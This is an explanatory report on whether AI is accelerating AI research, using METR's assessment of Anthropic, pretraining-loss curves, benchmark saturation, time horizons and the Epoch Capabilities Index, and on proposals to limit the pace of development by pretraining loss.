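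An intelligence explosion doesn't have to keep accelerating until it reaches the limit. If AI research became ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks this alone would create many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion, because companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

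## Is AI already speeding up its own progress?

The thresholds and simulations in the previous sections mostly describe research that AI has taken over completely. In 2026, people still directed the research at the leading companies, but AI did enough of the work to speed it up noticeably. Published figures for the speed-up range from about 1.4-fold to 12-fold. They differ so much mainly because some are based on the amount of code produced, some on how productive employees feel, and others on how fast the models improve.

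### More code than research

According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Eight times as much code can produce less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. The gain is larger if extra code can partly make up for a shortage of the other work. The Cobb–Douglas formula allows for this and, with equal weight on each kind of work,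 gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output for eight times as much code. In an informal research update in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa also argues that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold figure implies that individual researchers work more than twice as fast.

Some of the extra code is also less valuable than the code people wrote before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because writing the code for one could take up to two days. With AI's help, the company's researchers now test many more ideas, but the ones they used to skip were presumably those that looked least promising.

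Employees' estimates have risen quickly. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff estimated roughly 4 times for Mythos Preview, a model the company introduced in 2026. By October, informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat averaged about 12 times for its most capable unreleased model. Staff voted in those polls by adding emoji to a message, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

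More formal surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR also noted that it had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Experiments could avoid this problem, but they have become difficult to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. It started a larger experiment with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understated the speed-up. METR also had trouble measuring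 how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

AI helps more with some parts of research than with others. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers. METR staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At Anthropic, AI was mainly helping people do research, though staff described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training.

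### The 15 percent threshold

In September, Cunningham and colleagues assessed whether AI's contribution was already large enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They used the condition described earlier, which requires that the effect of AI capability on research effort, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and r multiply to more than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Judging by past models, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, and they assume that making algorithms ten times as efficient adds the same amount. In the formula, this effect is 6.5, since 6.5 × ln 10 is about 15. Given their estimate that r is about 1, progress accelerates by itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

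The actual figure appears to be lower. If AI made research four times as productive while the ECI rose by 16 points, each point added ln 4/16, or about 9 percent. (These percentages are differences in natural logarithms, so they add up from one point to the next.)

The whole 16 points correspond to making algorithms about 12 times as efficient. When r is 1, research effort has to rise 12-fold over that stretch to keep progress at the same pace. AI supplied a fourfold increase, and the rest had to come from companies adding people and chips.

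The next table shows the result for other estimates of AI's contribution. The last column is the product of the three parts of the condition, and progress accelerates by itself only if that product is above 1.

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2 percent | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4 percent | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9 percent | 0.56 |
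| 12-fold | 16 percent | 1.01 |

The weakest step is treating employees' estimates of their own productivity as a measure of total research effort. Research effort also includes compute for experiments, which AI doesn't increase. If labour is a third of research spending, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, making labour four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6. That comes to 3 percent per ECI point, far below the threshold.

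The value of r is also uncertain enough that it could change the conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate mentioned earlier, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. At 9 percent per point, the loop would then already sustain itself. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42 percent. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding compute suggests that research effort has recently grown faster than the assumed threefold a year, which would lower r unless efficiency gains have sped up too.

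Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating AI's contribution from company spending rather than employees' impressions. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. The resulting increase in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For the loop to reach the threshold, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending under the 30 percent figure, or all of it under the 15 percent figure. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

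Their calculation suggests that the loop was probably too weak over the period as a whole. It is less informative about the latest models, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gives a more direct estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models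 but did not try the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

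Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

A single large improvement can also look like a lasting acceleration. Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than Anthropic's previous best and scored much higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit one jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the scores also fit a jump followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old rate, which would still be an acceleration, though smaller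 than METR's estimate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR's judgement deserves some weight because its staff saw that evidence and Anthropic did not control their conclusions. But METR says both its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw.

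Anthropic had given a slightly lower figure in August, writing in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

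### Why a twofold speed-up may need tenfold labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two if it is responsible for doubling the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

AI capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Suppose each normally triples in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace means two ninefold improvements in a year, or 81-fold overall. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold that year, which is normally three years of algorithmic progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal pace to allow for other assumptions.

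Research labour then has to rise by even more, because better algorithms also require experiments. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for October is tenfold.

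This is close to the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls, but the two estimates only weakly support each other. Cotra says the figure could plausibly be well above or below tenfold, and the polls were very informal. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up. If hiring or better training methods caused part of it, AI's contribution to labour could be much smaller.

If both figures are roughly right, returns to labour are diminishing strongly. Employees who work ten or twelve times as fast have made the company's models improve only about twice as fast. Economists would expect this when experiments need scarce compute and good ideas become harder to find.

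### The two loss curves

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to act as an assistant. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

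Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the curve as part of a discussion of how companies could use such measures to limit the pace of development. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, says METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the sizes of their improvements aren't comparable.

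Benchmark scores don't show the same change. Neither the ECI nor METR's similar index, the MCI, has a break in its trend at the time OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Anthropic's AECI scores did start rising faster, but about four months earlier.

### Four explanations

Researchers and commentators have proposed four main explanations for these changes. They can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what happens next:

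| Explanation | What it could explain | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Faster gains in both loss and benchmark scores | Progress speeds up further as models improve, at every company with similar models |
| OpenAI delayed the growth of its pretraining | The break in OpenAI's loss | The loss falls quickly until OpenAI has caught up, then more slowly; companies that had no delay show little or no break |
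| Large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late | The break in Anthropic's benchmark scores | A single rise in the rate of improvement, with little effect on loss |
| Models differ in how well they use longer answers | The mismatch between loss and benchmark scores | The two measures keep changing pace at different times |

Another LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), makes the case for a delay at OpenAI in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. The loss began to fall faster at almost exactly that time. OpenAI could then have made several larger training runs in quick succession, using chips it had acquired during the delay. All of this could have happened without extra help from AI.

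Anthropic's curve, published about ten days after METR's analysis of OpenAI's, gives this explanation some support. OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. If the delay explains most of the break in OpenAI's curve, a company without such a delay should have a smaller break, and Anthropic does. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, which a delay at OpenAI can't explain. AI labour could have contributed at both companies.

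The timing is also consistent with AI labour speeding up progress. In dprkay's view, research progress takes perhaps three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later training. Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster in October, and OpenAI's loss began falling faster four months later, in February, which roughly fits that gap. This is weak evidence, since the two changes happened at different companies.

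The argument about reinforcement learning starts from an earlier acceleration in 2024, when the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast, around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that this acceleration was mostly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's change, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough to do much research. The simplest explanation for Anthropic's change may be that the company adopted the same training methods later.

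Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning did cause much of the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI found the acceleration in three measures of capability but not in a fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and cannot use outside tools. Reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up.

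METR's findings partly fit this account, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher it interviewed favoured an explanation that the company redacted, leaving only the label "non-AI factor". METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. METR credits AI, while nostalgebraist's account requires the new training methods to keep producing gains at the higher rate. That may get harder if, as dprkay suspects, reinforcement learning already uses so much of the training compute that its share can't double again. If Anthropic's progress stays fast or speeds up after that share stops growing, AI labour will become the more likely explanation.

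Reinforcement learning can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because loss measures a model before that stage of training begins. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved ECI scores but hardly changed the loss.

In a note published on 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation for why OpenAI's faster gains in pretraining didn't show up in benchmark scores. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning. The ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful, so a model that makes better use of long outputs can score higher even if its loss barely changes. OpenAI may have improved its models mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly through pretraining afterwards, in which case benchmark scores could have risen steadily throughout.

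The researchers present this as a possible explanation and haven't tested it. One test would be to give OpenAI's models the same benchmarks with a strict limit on answer length. If the explanation is right, those scores should follow the loss more closely.

The public evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause. A delay probably explains a good part of OpenAI's break in trend, and late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning may explain how Anthropic's began. The best evidence that AI labour now sustains Anthropic's pace is in the non-public parts of METR's report.

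### Full automation and what follows it

Even if AI labour is the main cause, an intelligence explosion need not follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research from evidence that progress would keep accelerating after that. AI could take over all the research next year and then run into steeply diminishing returns, or full automation could take a decade and then start an explosion.

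METR's findings strongly persuaded Davidson that full automation is closer than he had thought, because AI already speeds up research more than he expected and is improving faster. They made him only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. For that, the research loop has to be strong enough to speed up progress even when compute is fixed. He divides the loop into three stages:

- **From capability to labour.** Higher ECI scores give a company more useful research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he did before, because labour rose so much during what amounted to two years of ordinary progress.
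- **From labour to research effort.** More labour raises total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments gets in the way. Here he changed his mind only slightly.
- **From research effort to capability.** More effort produces better models. He thinks this effect is a little stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent progress came from improvements that were easier to make than before.

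The second stage is the hardest to judge from Anthropic's experience. Its training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. The doubling of progress therefore counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless unless compute grows faster too. But it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, or if a shortage began to matter only at several times today's pace. Davidson wrote in the version of his article published six days earlier that the doubling ruled out strong versions of the compute objection. He claims less in the revised version, which fits the evidence better. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

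If progress doubled without much extra labour from AI, then research effort must produce more progress than people thought, unless other inputs, such as hiring or compute for experiments, also started growing much faster. Doubting that AI caused the acceleration can therefore strengthen the third stage.

The first stage may be weaker than Davidson suggests when judged by Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI scores were rising by about 29 points a year. If the 12-fold speed-up in the staff polls was real and all came in that year, each point added (ln 12)/29, or about 9 percent, assuming that AECI and ECI points are the same size. This matches the September estimate because capability rose quickly along with labour. For 9 percent to meet the threshold, r would have to be about 1.8.

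## What do capability scores still measure once models pass human level?

Most evidence about the pace of AI progress comes from time horizons, the ECI and pretraining loss. All three depend on material that people produced, whether timed attempts at tasks, questions with known answers, or ordinary text. As models improve, suitable material gets harder to find. A measure's scale can also make the same progress appear to speed up or slow down.

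### One program, three rates of progress

Elo ratings show how much the scale matters. If a player's rating is D points above its opponent's, its odds of winning (leaving out draws) are

odds = 10^(D/400).

If a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its odds of winning rise by a factor of 10^0.25, or 1.78, every year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won (percent) |
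|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99 |

The program's Elo rating rises linearly, and its odds of winning rise exponentially. Its win rate shows sharply diminishing returns, rising 26 percentage points in the first two years and only 2 in the last two.

Ord points out that if a measure A grows past every level by a fixed date, so does its logarithm. This kind of growth, called a singularity, therefore appears on both scales or neither. But whether progress is speeding up can depend on the scale. If A grows as t¹⁰, where t is time, it gains more each year than the last, while its logarithm grows as 10 log t and gains less each year.

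Even singular growth can disappear if one of the scales has a maximum. Ord compares the average time between a system's failures with its accuracy. A similar example counts the tasks a system completes per failure, which is 1 divided by its error rate. Suppose accuracy starts at 90 percent and rises by 2 points a month:

| Month | Accuracy (percent) | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
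| 2 | 94 | 17 |
| 4 | 98 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | infinite |

Accuracy rises at a constant rate, while the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite in the fifth month. The system has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, not infinitely intelligent. Ord compares this infinity to one that appeared at the edge of a black hole in the first mathematical description of such an object. Physicists took decades to establish that it came only from their choice of coordinates.

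### Slowing down near the top of a test

Scores on a test with a maximum have to level off, even if the models taking it keep improving at the same rate.

Suppose the best model scores 5 percent when the benchmark is launched, and the odds of solving a problem then rise by the same factor, about 2.6, every two months:

| Months since launch | Score (percent) | Gain over two months (points) |
|---|---|---|
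| 0 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 |
| 8 | 70 | 23 |
| 10 | 86 | 16 |
| 12 | 94 | 8 |
| 14 | 97.6 | 4 |

No later model could add more than 2.4 points, however much better it was, so someone who saw only the last three rows might mistake that limit for stalling progress in mathematics.

The last few points on a test may also reflect errors in the test more than the models' ability. If 3 percent of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 97 percent. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

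Researchers can still get some information from a saturated test by looking at individual questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a question saturated if the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly, and estimates ability only from the remaining questions. For saturated questions, it collects the transcripts of correct answers to be judged, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

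### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, because there can always be a longer task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time T:

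chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b).

Here H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 33 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Success rates also vary a lot among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

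The human times are uncertain too. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project they are working on, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that errors in these times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and that counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But in March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

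These errors matter less for measuring the pace of progress. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time is still correct. In ErnestScribbler's calculations, the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, he couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they were and the models' recent progress look too slow.

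Changing the tasks can also change the trend. In January, METR (2026) recalculated its horizons with a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The same models' horizons now seemed to have grown about 17-fold a year instead of 10-fold.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always require the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would seem to speed up through the first range and slow down after it.

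The fitted curve can also mislead when there are few tasks of a given length. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down.

### The shortage of long tasks

In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues at METR added longer tasks in their November update, but concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even as they improved rapidly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish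 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, timing people on the tasks soon becomes impractical. If three experts each attempted ten 160-hour tasks, the work would take 4,800 hours in total, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. If a task took a year, horizons would grow about tenfold before anyone finished it. METR can instead estimate how long people would take, as it did for the new long tasks, but the scale then depends on a guess about work that nobody has timed.

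The update also included tasks that require judgement. Besides failing to design useful tests for METR's staff, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet automate the organisation's work.

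Time horizons for ordinary work may be much shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

We should expect some gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most work depends on context and has no clear pass mark. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continued, progress on METR's tasks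 would overstate progress in the research work that AI self-improvement depends on.

### How the ECI joins old tests to new ones

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks, so that harder tests can take over from those that models have nearly finished. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. A standard form of the equation is

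expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has a difficulty of 170, and a is 0.1 for both:

| Model's ability | Score on old benchmark (percent) | Score on new benchmark (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50 | 2 |
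| 150 | 88 | 12 |
| 170 | 98 | 50 |
| 190 | 99.8 | 88 |

The old benchmark separates a model at 130 from one at 150 but hardly separates 170 from 190, while the new one separates 170 from 190 but hardly separates 130 from 150. Scores from models tested on both show how much harder the new one is. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar index to track the price of AI services. It anchors the scale by first fitting ten well-covered benchmarks, so that newer ones with few scores can't distort it.

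The size of a point on such a scale is arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI's abilities, Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, much as an Elo point does, so steady growth in the ECI means exponential growth in those odds. This doesn't show how much more research a model can do with an extra point, so Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate that separately for their 15 percent threshold.

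The index also becomes less certain at the top. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, more than the distance between the two models that define the scale. Most older benchmarks can't separate models at that level, so the newest scores depend heavily on a few hard tests and any flaws in them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a statistical change that estimates this uncertainty better. Even with better estimates, someone still has to write harder questions and establish the right answers.

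### The case for pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can be measured without questions or graders. A model reads text it has not seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

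In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. He thinks most techniques for building AI systems draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He equates prediction with compression, because a computer can store text in less space if it can predict what comes next. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica agrees that loss has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete, and notes that reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity capabilities advanced as loss improved.

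Loss can also keep measuring progress after a model passes the people who wrote the text. Suppose a document gives a large number followed by its prime factors. The writer may have chosen the factors and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that predicts the factors has to find them, which can be extremely hard.

Pachocki also proposed using loss to limit the pace of AI development. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI systems. Most of the objections concern this proposal, but they also apply to loss as a measure of progress.

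### What loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises three drawbacks he sees in basing limits on loss. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change it through how they set up training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

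Kaplan's examples, as oaoage lists them, compare loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss yet scores 12 points below o3. The difference is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

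Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Going by loss alone, progress at OpenAI would seem to have almost stopped during that time, even though its models learned to reason at length before answering.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, measured how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its loss before post-training, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens. At the same loss, models gained 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year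 overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast.

If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doesn't know whether it would hold. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, which might make progress at fixed loss faster than in the past. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the proposal as part of a broader set of limits.

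Companies can also manipulate loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but a company might find subtler ones, or change its training method in a way that makes loss hard to interpret. Limits could also lead companies to save up better algorithms without using them in a large training run. The published loss would then understate what those companies could build.

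Another difficulty is that whether returns are diminishing depends on the lowest possible loss, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows what that is. Some text, such as a random password, is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Suppose loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and then to 0.75. If the lowest possible loss is 0.70, each step halved the avoidable loss, and progress hasn't slowed by that measure. If the lowest possible loss is close to zero, the first step removed about 11 percent of the avoidable loss and the second about 6 percent, so returns are diminishing.

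A given loss does not correspond to any particular ability. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A company could therefore predict its next model's loss fairly precisely without knowing whether that model could run a research project.

### When AI writes the text

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Cotra and Denain. Coding agents are doing more and more of the programming at AI companies, and if AI wrote part of the sample, a falling loss could partly mean that newer models are better at predicting code written by other models.

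Average loss has two parts, the unpredictability of the writer and the errors in the model's probabilities:

average loss = writer's unpredictability + cost of the model's errors.

AI-written text can be more regular than human text, which lowers the first part. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on human code and 0.4 on AI code. If the share of AI code in the test rises from 20 to 60 percent, average loss falls from 0.88 to 0.64, even though the model has not improved.

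A fixed sample prevents that change, but newer models probably train on more AI-written code and so get better at predicting it. If half of the sample is AI-written and the loss on that half falls from 0.4 to 0.3, average loss falls by 0.05, even if the model is no better at predicting human-written code.

A more capable model also isn't always better at predicting a weaker one. The best predictor of a model's output is an exact copy of that model, including its mistakes. A stronger model is scored on how well it predicts the weaker model's code, even if it would have written better code itself. The same is true of human text, but much human text also describes experiments and events, which a model can predict better if it knows more about the world. AI-written text can be useful in the same way if it contains information from outside the model. For example, predicting the result of an experiment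 that an agent ran and recorded still requires understanding the experiment.

Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other sources, and his main finding hardly changed between them. This is some evidence that the choice of text matters little, and it weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve exaggerates progress because newer models train more heavily on code. But he didn't separate human text from AI text, so the comparison can't show how much AI authorship matters.

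That separation is difficult because the test text also has to be new to the model. Text from before language models became common is almost certainly human, but models may have trained on it. Ivanov avoided this by using only text from after the models' training data ended, but that is also the text AI is most likely to have written. Private archives of older human writing would avoid both problems if no developer had trained on them. Developers could also report loss separately for human writing, AI writing and recorded experimental results, which would show whether models were learning more about the world or mainly about other models' output.

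## How can anyone tell that a result is good when people no longer set the standard?

Whether an AI's gains are shrinking also depends on who decides what counts as a gain. People can fix a rule for a machine to apply, as when a computer decides who won a game of Go. They can judge each result themselves, as they do with essays. Or the AI system can set its own tasks or rewards. "Progress" means something different in each case:

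| Who sets the standard | Examples | What "progress" means |
|---|---|---|
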